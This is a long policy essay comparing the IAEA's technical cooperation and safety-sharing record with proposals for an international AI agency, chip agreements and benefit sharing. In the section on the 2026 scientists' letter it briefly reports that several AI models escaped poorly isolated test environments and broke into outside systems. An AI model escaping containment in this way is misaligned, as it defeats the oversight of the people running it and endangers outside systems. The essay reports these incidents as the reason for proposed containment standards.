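In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the agency could not demand access to bombed sites until it condemned the bombing (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By 4 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

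## What has been shared in practice: technical cooperation and safety methods

Technical cooperation is the part of the nuclear bargain that the IAEA runs itself, so its records are the best place to see what sharing under an international body looks like. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, put Iran's technical cooperation at $15.6 million from 1997 to 2007, or about $1.4 million a year. That was much less than Iran got from the governments and companies that supplied its reactors and the smugglers who supplied its centrifuges.

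### From request to delivery

Projects start with a request from a member state and follow a two-year cycle. Suppose a health ministry wants to open a radiotherapy clinic. According to GAO, the country sends the agency a short concept in September of the year before approval. Agency officials screen it over the autumn, and the ministry develops the full proposal by March. The secretariat decides by July which projects to back. Member states discuss them at the General Conference in September, and the Board of Governors approves the list in November. That approval covers the whole project, which usually lasts three or four years.

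The agency then buys equipment, sends experts, runs courses and pays for fellowships abroad. For the clinic, it might buy a treatment machine, send a physicist to calibrate it and train two local doctors in another country. In the 2000s about 1,600 people a year received fellowships.

The IAEA asked for outline proposals for the next cycle, 2028 and 2029, by 31 May 2026. It advised each state to use its previous allocation as a guide to its new budget, so a state's share depends heavily on what it received last time.

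### The size of the programme

The programme took in €135.4 million in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Most of this came through the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which each member is expected to contribute a set share. Members paid €91.2 million towards a target of €96 million, and the United States and China together provided about 41 per cent of the amount paid. Fifty of the 177 members paid nothing, including Iran and Spain. Spain's unpaid share, the larger of the two, equals about two fifths of the shortfall. Some governments also gave an extra €34.1 million in total for particular projects.

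The IAEA's technical cooperation programme reached 122 countries and territories in 2007 and now reaches about 150. Health, food and safety are still its largest fields, as they were in GAO's breakdown of the $93.3 million spent in 2007.

| Field | Share of spending, 2007 |
|---|---|
| Human health | 28.3% |
| Safety, security and emergency preparedness | 16.6% |
| Food and agriculture | 12.8% |
| Nuclear science | 8.2% |
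| Radioactive waste | 7.7% |
| Radioisotope production and radiation technology | 7.5% |
| Nuclear power and energy planning | 6.0% |
| Programme management | 4.6% |
| Water | 4.0% |
| Environment | 3.5% |
| Other, including the nuclear fuel cycle | 0.8% |

Brown and Kaplow found that IAEA help with projects related to the fuel cycle is associated with weapons programmes. Under the agency's narrow definition, such projects received less than $750,000 in 2007, though a wider definition that included reactors and waste would cover much more.

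Safeguards cost somewhat more than technical cooperation, at about €160 million a year, or a little under two fifths of the IAEA's regular budget. Members must contribute to that budget, and the IAEA recorded €423.3 million in contributions for 2024. Payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary, so the agency's funding has the same imbalance between inspection and sharing as the NPT.

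Direct supply between states can be far larger than IAEA technical cooperation. Egypt received about $1.3 million in technical cooperation in 2007. Russia agreed to lend it up to $25 billion for its power station at El Dabaa, enough to pay for the IAEA's entire technical cooperation programme for about 170 years at the 2024 level. The total value of nuclear trade can't be judged from one loan, but the loan shows why a government choosing between a weapon and a civilian industry would care more about what Russia or the United States offered than about the IAEA's projects.

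### A reward with few conditions

Help works as a reward only if a state can lose it. The American government makes its nuclear exports conditional. Before American companies can sell reactors or fuel to a country, the two governments need a 123 agreement, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The requirements of these agreements include safeguards, physical protection and American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses the material, according to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*.

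Technical cooperation has weaker conditions. A recipient needn't belong to the NPT or have all its nuclear material under safeguards. GAO found that Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, received $17.3 million from 1997 to 2007, more than Iran did. In 2007 the agency also spent money in 13 states that had been in the treaty for more than eighteen months, most of them for over a decade, without bringing the required safeguards agreement into force. Helping them posed little danger, since they were mostly poor countries with little or no nuclear industry, such as Chad and Sierra Leone, but the prospect of help had clearly not been enough to get them to bring the agreements into force.

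The IAEA was also slow to penalize countries for breaking the rules. Its Board found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but the agency did not restrict projects there until February 2007, after the Security Council had acted. In November 2008, the Board approved a study for a Syrian nuclear power plant while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor.

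The official in charge of the programme told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Her position follows from the Statute's limits on political conditions. She thought it more important to involve as many countries as possible than to exclude some on political grounds, and said that whether to limit a member's participation was for the Board to decide.

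American diplomats defended the policy on other grounds, telling GAO that paying the full American share helped maintain international support for the agency and its inspections. Agency officials likewise said that the benefits kept countries involved in safeguards. If they are right, the programme secures broad consent to an inspection system but does little to reward any one government for its restraint. That may be well worth $20 million or so a year to Washington, but the arrangement is quite unlike the exchange in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader stops sharing as soon as the laggard cheats.

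### What the auditors found about proliferation risk

GAO had already criticised the programme in 1997, and the American government responded by having the Department of Energy and its national laboratories review proposed projects. The 2009 audit found that the laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but had only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent.

The title of a request for technical help can be misleading. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor was the heavy-water one near Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's secretariat approved the request, and its Board turned it down only after the United States and others objected.

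The laboratories marked 43 of the 1,565 proposals as possible risks or as needing more information. The agency approved at least 34 of them. The State Department could document its response to only one, the Arak reactor. It said other records existed but it could not retrieve them.

The skills involved are often hard to classify as civilian or military. The agency applies safeguards to technical assistance in four areas: enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and the handling of plutonium. American officials pointed out that experience with ordinary power reactors could also help a state design a reactor to make plutonium. They gave the example of a hot cell, a shielded chamber in which technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. It can be used to produce medical isotopes, but it also has military uses, and nobody can judge the risk without knowing its technical details.

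Fellowships raise a similar problem. GAO counted 1,022 IAEA fellows who studied in the United States between 1997 and 2007. Only 23 came from countries outside the NPT or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and they studied subjects that included insects and soil. The more serious weakness was that the IAEA did not systematically track what its fellows did afterwards.

None of this shows that a project contributed to a bomb. The State Department said that no project in the listed states had been shown to do so, and the auditors replied that nobody could be confident with so little information. Both statements are reasonable. The agency's safeguards department has checked proposals and purchases since 2004, but the agency would not give the auditors the results, so its check may be much better than the American one or no better.

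Closer screening would probably be manageable. Forty-three doubtful proposals in nine years is about five a year, although reviewers who saw more than the titles might have found others. The main obstacle is that the agency keeps each proposal confidential between itself and the state that made it.

Two years later, Aloise, the GAO director responsible for the audit, reported some changes in the testimony *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011). Member states now saw project descriptions five weeks before the vote instead of two. The agency had launched an online system for keeping in touch with former fellows, who could choose whether to report what they were doing. The State Department had written rules that turned away fellows from state sponsors of terrorism. But an American energy official said the project descriptions were not much more useful than before and still not enough to judge the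 risk reliably. GAO did not verify the changes the IAEA reported.

### Outputs and outcomes

The auditors were also unable to establish how much good the programme did. In 2002 the agency set twelve performance measures, such as the number of members paying their full share. By 2006 it reported meeting six of them. It had missed one, could not measure another and gave no information on the remaining four. None of the twelve recorded results such as how many more cancer patients a country had treated. In 2007 the agency's internal auditors found that almost half the performance measures in a sample of projects had no baseline against which to judge improvement.

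After a project ended, the agency did not return two, three or five years later to check whether the equipment still worked. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the agency's partner on farming projects, commissioned an independent evaluation in 2007. The evaluators found that the partnership no longer yielded a high return and advised the FAO to withdraw its funding. The two organisations still run a joint centre.

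According to Aloise, the agency later cut the programme's 140 fields of activity to 30, limited each country to eight active projects and began developing standard performance indicators. Its 2024 statistics still measure delivery by money spent and by outputs, such as experts sent and courses held.

Individual projects have had measurable results. By 1997 the agency had helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which carries a disease fatal to cattle. Technicians bred male flies, sterilised them with radiation and released so many that wild females rarely produced offspring. Aloise also mentions that rice varieties bred from irradiated seed reached the market in Vietnam and Pakistan. These results give a farm ministry good reason to want the programme, but they don't show whether it has ever affected a decision about weapons, and the agency has never set out to measure that.

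### Safety advice before and after Chernobyl

About a sixth of the 2007 spending went on safety and security. Suppliers have a more direct interest in the recipient's success in this area, because a reactor accident can contaminate neighbouring countries and damage the nuclear industry everywhere.

The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 happened partly because engineers had kept safety knowledge to themselves. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had already revealed problems with the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In 1983, tests at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power instead. The designers did not make this danger clear to the operators at Chernobyl, who pressed the shutdown button moments before the explosion.

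In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a long and unusually frank account of the Chernobyl accident to a meeting at the IAEA. They put most of the blame on the operators and left out what reflected worst on the people who built the reactor. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted this explanation, but revised their view in 1992, in a report known as INSAG-7, after learning more about the reactor's design and earlier warnings about it.

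Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated one convention on early warning of nuclear accidents and another on helping the country affected. In 1989 power companies from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect each other's plants and exchange incident reports in confidence. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their plants and answer each other's questions, but the convention sets no penalties. Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors and made the reactors shut down faster.

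The IAEA's main contribution is to write safety standards and organise reviews against them. A government invites a team of foreign specialists, who typically spend two or three weeks at a power plant or with the national regulator. They compare what they find with the standards, make recommendations and often return to check progress. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) mentions one such visit, to Thailand's regulator. The government decides whether to invite a team and whether to act on its advice.

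Safety improved after Chernobyl. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common warning sign, fell by more than half worldwide between 1990 and the mid-2000s. Exchanges between operators probably helped, but companies also had better equipment and a strong commercial reason to keep their plants running. China built its nuclear industry with imported reactors and a good deal of foreign advice, and Schmidt Sciences quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as saying that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in nuclear power. That record is consistent with the idea that shared methods work, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

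Reviews can also miss the main problem. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but in 2007 an IAEA team found that it was effectively independent and suggested only that the law make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan replaced it with a regulator separate from the ministry.

### Helping a rival to guard its weapons

Reactor safety is a fairly easy subject for cooperation because much of the knowledge is commercial or public. Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines a harder subject, the sharing of methods for keeping nuclear weapons and materials safe from accident, theft or unauthorised use. It compares US dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to determine when the United States has shared these methods.

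By the early 1960s, American engineers had developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. US officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would hit American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech. The early locks were simple enough for Soviet engineers to build their own once they knew the principle, so the Americans did not need to share a design. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, although it might have done so anyway.

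After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that someone would steal poorly guarded uranium or plutonium. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992. They then worked together for years on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and also discussed warhead safety. The work required long contact at secret sites, which the laboratories could arrange because their scientists had come to know and trust each other.

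By the 1990s, the locks on American nuclear weapons were complex electronic systems built into the warhead. The Clinton administration considered sharing them with China but decided not to. The New York Times reported in 2007 that officials had feared revealing too much about American weapons. The two countries' weapons laboratories began contacts in the mid-1990s, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

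After 2001, the Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan and also withheld the locks. According to the same newspaper report, it spent almost $100 million on other help, including training and detection equipment. Pakistani officers suspected that the Americans really wanted to find out where the weapons were and how to disable them, and they restricted what American experts could see.

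Ding concludes that the complexity of a method matters as much as political will. A government can share a simple method by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Hymans found hard to transfer in civilian programmes. Specialists can pass that on only by working closely together. To fit an advanced lock to a foreign warhead, they would have to discuss how the warhead works, and the donor would probably reveal something about its own warheads. Such cooperation therefore needs scientists who already have a relationship, which governments can't create quickly.

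The argument is persuasive about why transfers are difficult, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of the scientists' ties from that of the politics around them. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on good terms with Washington, which was willing to pay. The NPT forbids the United States to help Pakistan make nuclear weapons, so American lawyers had reason to be cautious whatever the technology. No country has suffered an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, including the two that were refused the locks, so nobody can measure how much danger the shared methods removed.

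Civilian cooperation with China lasted longer. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the first exchanges with Russia, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. In 2016 the US and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Strategic rivalry has since halted official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped to hold unofficial talks at the centre that July. The building and the personal contacts remain, which may make the official programme easier to restart.

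RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to suggest that incident reporting may be a safer subject for the two countries than technical methods.

### Why safety help is hard to use as payment

Most safety help is of limited use in a bargain because the donor also benefits when the recipient's reactors and weapons are safe. A threat to withdraw the help is therefore not very credible. In 1995, for example, the United States would have wanted Russian plutonium guarded whether or not Russia promised anything in return, and leaving it unguarded to punish a breach would have increased the danger to Americans.

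Three Eastern European countries agreed to close working nuclear reactors on safety grounds in return for EU membership, which safety advice alone would not have persuaded them to do. Lithuania agreed to close its two Chernobyl-type reactors, at Ignalina, as a condition of joining, and shut the second in 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia accepted similar terms for some of their older reactors. Membership gave all three countries access to a large market, and the EU helped pay for the closures.

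## Proposals to apply the bargain to AI

Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" want inspections like the agency's and say little about the help it gives. Fewer proposals copy the exchange, in which a country would get chips, AI systems or market access only if it accepted controls. The difference affects who would join. A government that fears an accident or a rival may admit inspectors without getting anything in return, but other governments need to be offered something they value that the provider can withdraw.

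### Inspectors without an exchange

OpenAI made one of the first prominent proposals in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI systems far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. The three wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. They did not suggest giving anything to countries that had no such projects.

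António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. Speaking to the Security Council the following month, he also named the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science as models. He wanted the new body to help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks and run whatever monitoring governments agreed on. This covers both of the IAEA's aims, but he did not make the help conditional on monitoring, so a government that refused monitoring could presumably still have received help.

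By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter. They were concerned about AI that can carry out cyberattacks, after several models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set containment standards, keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. They also want developers to keep frontier models air-gapped (physically disconnected from outside networks) at first.

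The letter's proposal does not involve sharing technology, and it may not need to, because only a few companies build such models and a company that contains them properly protects itself as well as others. But the proposed body would have nothing to offer a government that preferred to let its own developers take the risk.

### Making access depend on controls

The first detailed designs came from researchers later in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divided the IAEA's functions among different bodies. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies, would give more countries access to advanced AI. Two other bodies would build scientific consensus and carry out safety research. This division still allows an exchange, since the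 Collaborative could refuse countries that failed the Governance Organisation's checks, but the two institutions would have to agree on each refusal.

In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (2023), Harry Law and Ho then asked whether one body should both spread AI and guard against its misuse. The IAEA has done both for nuclear technology for decades, largely without making access to the technology a reward for accepting safeguards.

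*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) relies on trade instead of knowledge sharing. Its lead author, Robert Trager, had developed the formal model of knowledge sharing with Stafford a year earlier. Under the 2023 proposal, an International AI Organization would examine how each country regulates civilian AI and certify those that meet international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification, so a country that didn't apply them could lose its certification.

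If a carmaker designed its brakes with an AI system developed in a country that had lost its certificate, certified countries would refuse the cars, even if the carmaker had done nothing wrong. This would give exporters a reason to press their government to regulate AI developers properly, or to buy AI from a country that already does. Customs officers cannot tell which system designed a car, so the ban would depend on paperwork from suppliers. The ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it, and they might hesitate to use it against a large trading partner.

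Trager and colleagues took this design partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with the listed countries as riskier. The system relies on the threat of losing access to foreign markets, which countries need every day, rather than on an offer of technology.

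In *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's speech, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe returned to the nuclear model. The paper proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to act together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The third depends mainly on controlling exports of AI hardware, which a few allied countries dominate.

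The United States briefly had a similar policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them at all. Most other countries faced a limit of roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027. A government in this group could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's, and companies could import more if they met security requirements. American officials would have enforced the terms through export licences.

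The rule was a conditional offer of technology from the leading country, with a penalty the leader could impose alone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. States without nuclear weapons had made much the same complaint about their status under the draft NPT. The rule was withdrawn before anyone could see whether countries would change their policies to get more chips.

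### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) is the fullest survey of what an exchange could offer. Claire Dennis and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI. They do not propose a treaty. They use "benefit sharing" for any deliberate effort to spread the gains from advanced AI between countries, and group the options into three forms:

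- resources for developing and using AI, such as computing power, data and skills;
- access to finished AI systems;
- a share of the money that AI earns.

Suppose a farm ministry wants to advise farmers by telephone in several local languages. A foreign company could let the ministry use its model cheaply over the internet. A donor could instead supply chips and train local engineers to run a freely downloadable model in the ministry's own data centre. Or the ministry could receive money to hire human advisers.

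The choice affects what a supplier can do if the country later breaks an agreement. The company can switch off its online model the same day, which stops the telephone service until the ministry finds another model. The chips would keep working for years, although the ministry might struggle to replace them. Nobody can take back the engineers' training or a model the ministry has already downloaded. A donor can stop sending money at any time, but money has the problem Stafford and Trager identified, because the leader may no longer need to pay once its lead is wide enough.

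Suppliers can also provide computing power without giving up the chips, by renting out time on them. If a country rents chips in a foreign data centre, the owner can end the contract and may be able to detect a very large training run. The supplier thus provides a useful service while keeping some control, as with fuel deliveries to Italy and Japan. The renter may dislike the arrangement because of that control.

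Dennis and colleagues find three main motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is economic growth and development that includes poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, so that these countries can make their own choices about AI instead of depending on foreign companies. The third is geopolitical and includes winning partners.

A knowledge-sharing bargain belongs under the third motive, and it conflicts with self-determination. The supplier can enforce a promise only if the recipient fears being cut off, but a country that wants self-determination tries to ensure that a cut-off would not harm it. So chips, skills and downloadable models suit the recipient better, while online access suits the supplier. Development aid avoids the conflict because the donor asks for no restraint in return.

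Most existing schemes are of this unconditional kind. France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, governments, companies and foundations launched a public-interest AI partnership called Current AI with $400 million, about three times what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme received in 2024. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), an earlier paper by O'Keefe and colleagues, addressed the third form of sharing by proposing that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

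### An agency backed by a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, contains one of the most complete plans for applying the bargain to AI. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a separate Secure Chips Agreement that would support it, as the NPT supports the IAEA. The agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote research and access. It could provide training, computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods.

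Belfield adapts the wording of the IAEA Statute but gives the new agency a wider task. The agency would try to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely, whether or not it had helped them.

The plan starts with national regulation of large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. Suppose a company wants to carry out a run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that several governments had adopted or proposed when Belfield wrote. The main steps would be as follows:

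1. The company notifies its government in advance and submits an assessment of the risks. The government might eventually have to approve the run.
2. The company shows that it can protect the model from theft.
3. Auditors watch for secret training runs. In one method, they send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work. The auditors do not learn what the work is.
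4. Independent evaluators test the model during and after training. If they cannot show that it is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests or further precautions before release.

The international agency would check that countries operate such a system. At first, its staff would compare what companies publish with what they have promised. The staff would then add remote monitoring and, in time, visit data centres, where they could check chips for tampering.

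Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. To enforce this, each chip would have a unique number in a register, suppliers would record who held it, and auditors would check a random sample. Later chips might have built-in features that help inspectors.

A country cut off from new chips would fall behind gradually. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as the run that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If growth were even over those seven years, computing power would increase about 3.7 times a year, and a country that could only reuse its existing chips would fall behind the frontier by a factor of about 14 in two years. This would be a serious penalty for a country that wants to compete, unless it could make such chips or buy them elsewhere.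 However, the country could still use the chips it already owns to run any dangerous model it had trained before the breach.

The plan requires little of recipients compared with the NPT. A non-nuclear-weapon state promises never to build a bomb, whereas a certified country could build the world's most advanced AI if it followed the rules. In practice few could afford to, since Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars. Trager and colleagues' certificates and O'Keefe's commitments are broadly similar. All three plans offer access in exchange for oversight, while in Stafford and Trager's game the laggard receives knowledge in exchange for giving up its research altogether. Two certified rivals could therefore keep racing each other, although with more precautions.

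Belfield also proposes a joint frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment and then fold their remaining projects into the joint one. This comes closer to renunciation, because the allies would give up separate development for a share in a larger project. Agreements with adversaries, the countries most likely to race with the United States, would come last.

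A training run would come under scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations, about five times the 2 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4 took. Belfield wants governments to raise this threshold over time so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems. Countries could then build, without special oversight, models that had been at the frontier some years before. This would keep the burden on industry low, but it assumes that older frontier models become safe enough for anyone to have.

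Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge, visible data centres. The case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread a training run over many small sites. Critics have also objected that the leading states do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear technology in 1957. Belfield replies that these states agree more than the critics suggest, and that government testing of new models will supply the missing evidence.

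The evidence since then has caused more alarm than agreement. Soon after the incidents that prompted the scientists' letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and attributes the incidents mainly to poor engineering. Even the exchange of test results, the first stage of Belfield's plan, has met political obstacles. The Trump administration did not lift its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to CNA.

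### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, brought the idea of an international body back to the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The one-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had its first 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

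The signatories ask companies for transparent safety procedures, including compulsory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other and ensure that countries in every region have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

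Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, but the text does not mention the agency. The signatories want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they do not make access conditional on accepting oversight, and they name no penalty for a country or company that refuses oversight. They most clearly want to spread the ability to test AI, which would help smaller countries judge the systems they buy. As with reactor safety, the countries providing this ability would have little reason to withhold it as a punishment.

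Stubb and Støre have left the form of the institution open. Stubb told Politico that they would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want people to reject the idea because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take it up because they are more focused than the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, adds that France, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and China were missing from the list of supporting states. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the call and urged members to explore such an institution.

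The follow-up has been modest. Nine more countries signed, and the leaders met online in October to discuss next steps. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot scheme for reporting incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). Such a scheme could start without a treaty or an agency, but it would need reports from frontier model developers, most of which are in two countries whose governments have not signed.

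France led a separate declaration, the Paris call, on 9 November. Its supporters include a small group of governments and ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a common format, which would let outsiders compare models. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who supports the contents but expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up.

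### The proposals compared

In the table, "exchange" means that a country would lose what it receives if it did not accept the controls.

| Proposal | What it copies | What would be shared | What recipients or developers accept | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Inspectorate | Nothing | Inspection, audits and limits on large projects | An international authority | Not specified |
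| Guterres (2023) | Inspectorate and help, not linked | Help in using AI | Monitoring that governments agree on | A new UN body | Not specified |
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Inspectorate and help, in separate bodies | Access to advanced AI | International standards and possibly monitoring | A governance organisation | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Exchange | Access to markets and specialised hardware | National regulation that meets international standards | An international organisation that certifies countries | Import bans and hardware export controls |
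| O'Keefe (2024) | Exchange | Benefits of safe frontier AI | Regulation at home and joint export controls | Mainly member governments | Restricted hardware supplies |
| US diffusion rule (2025, withdrawn) | Exchange | Advanced chips | Security requirements and aligned export controls | The US government | Loss of import permission |
| Dennis and colleagues (2025) | Neither; a survey of options | Resources, access to systems or income | Depends on the motive for sharing | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |
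| Belfield (2024) | Exchange | Chips, skills and computing infrastructure | Certified national regulation of frontier AI | An International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips |
| Norwegian-Finnish call (2026) | Inspectorate and help, not linked | Scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation | Testing by companies, incident reports by governments | Independent evaluators and perhaps a new institution | Not specified |
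| Scientists' letter (2026) | Inspectorate | Nothing | Containment standards | An international body | Not specified |
| Paris call (2026) | Neither; a voluntary pledge | Warnings and risk assessments | Some independent testing and emergency shutdown | Independent testers | Not specified |

The exchanges all rely on goods or markets that a supplier can withhold. None includes the steady transfer of the leader's own research that Stafford and Trager proposed for a rival that stays out of the race. The exchanges seem to reflect the conclusion nuclear suppliers reached after 1974, that a condition works best when it is attached to something the buyer needs regularly.

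### What Washington offers and refuses

The United States would have to supply much of what these plans promise, but its government rejects the kind of institution they describe. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Donald Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, though he said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

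The US administration has preferred voluntary promises at home. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord gives American officials no power to inspect companies, so they could hardly offer such inspections to another country in a treaty.

The IAEA's own director general, Rafael Grossi, reportedly opposes global control of AI as well.

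The United States shares AI technology on different terms than the IAEA bargain. Under a programme that Trump ordered in July 2025, American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and software with government support. In its AI plan that month, the administration warned that countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. Buyers must respect American export controls, but they do not have to limit their own AI development or accept international inspection. Suppliers that compete for customers in this way have less freedom to impose conditions, as the United States found when Egypt turned to Russia for reactors.

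The same government is also building a club of suppliers and partners. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that they will set up working groups on security, supply chains and the deployment of AI. The club resembles O'Keefe's plan in its membership and its attention to hardware, but it lacks his commitments to regulate frontier AI and to share its benefits with countries outside the club.

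### China's offer of help

China has put more emphasis on sharing. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups and barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

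These proposals resemble the sharing half of the IAEA's bargain, and developing countries would not have to give up any line of AI research to benefit. China could gain customers and diplomatic support, and an international norm against technological barriers would strengthen its case against the American chip controls aimed at it.

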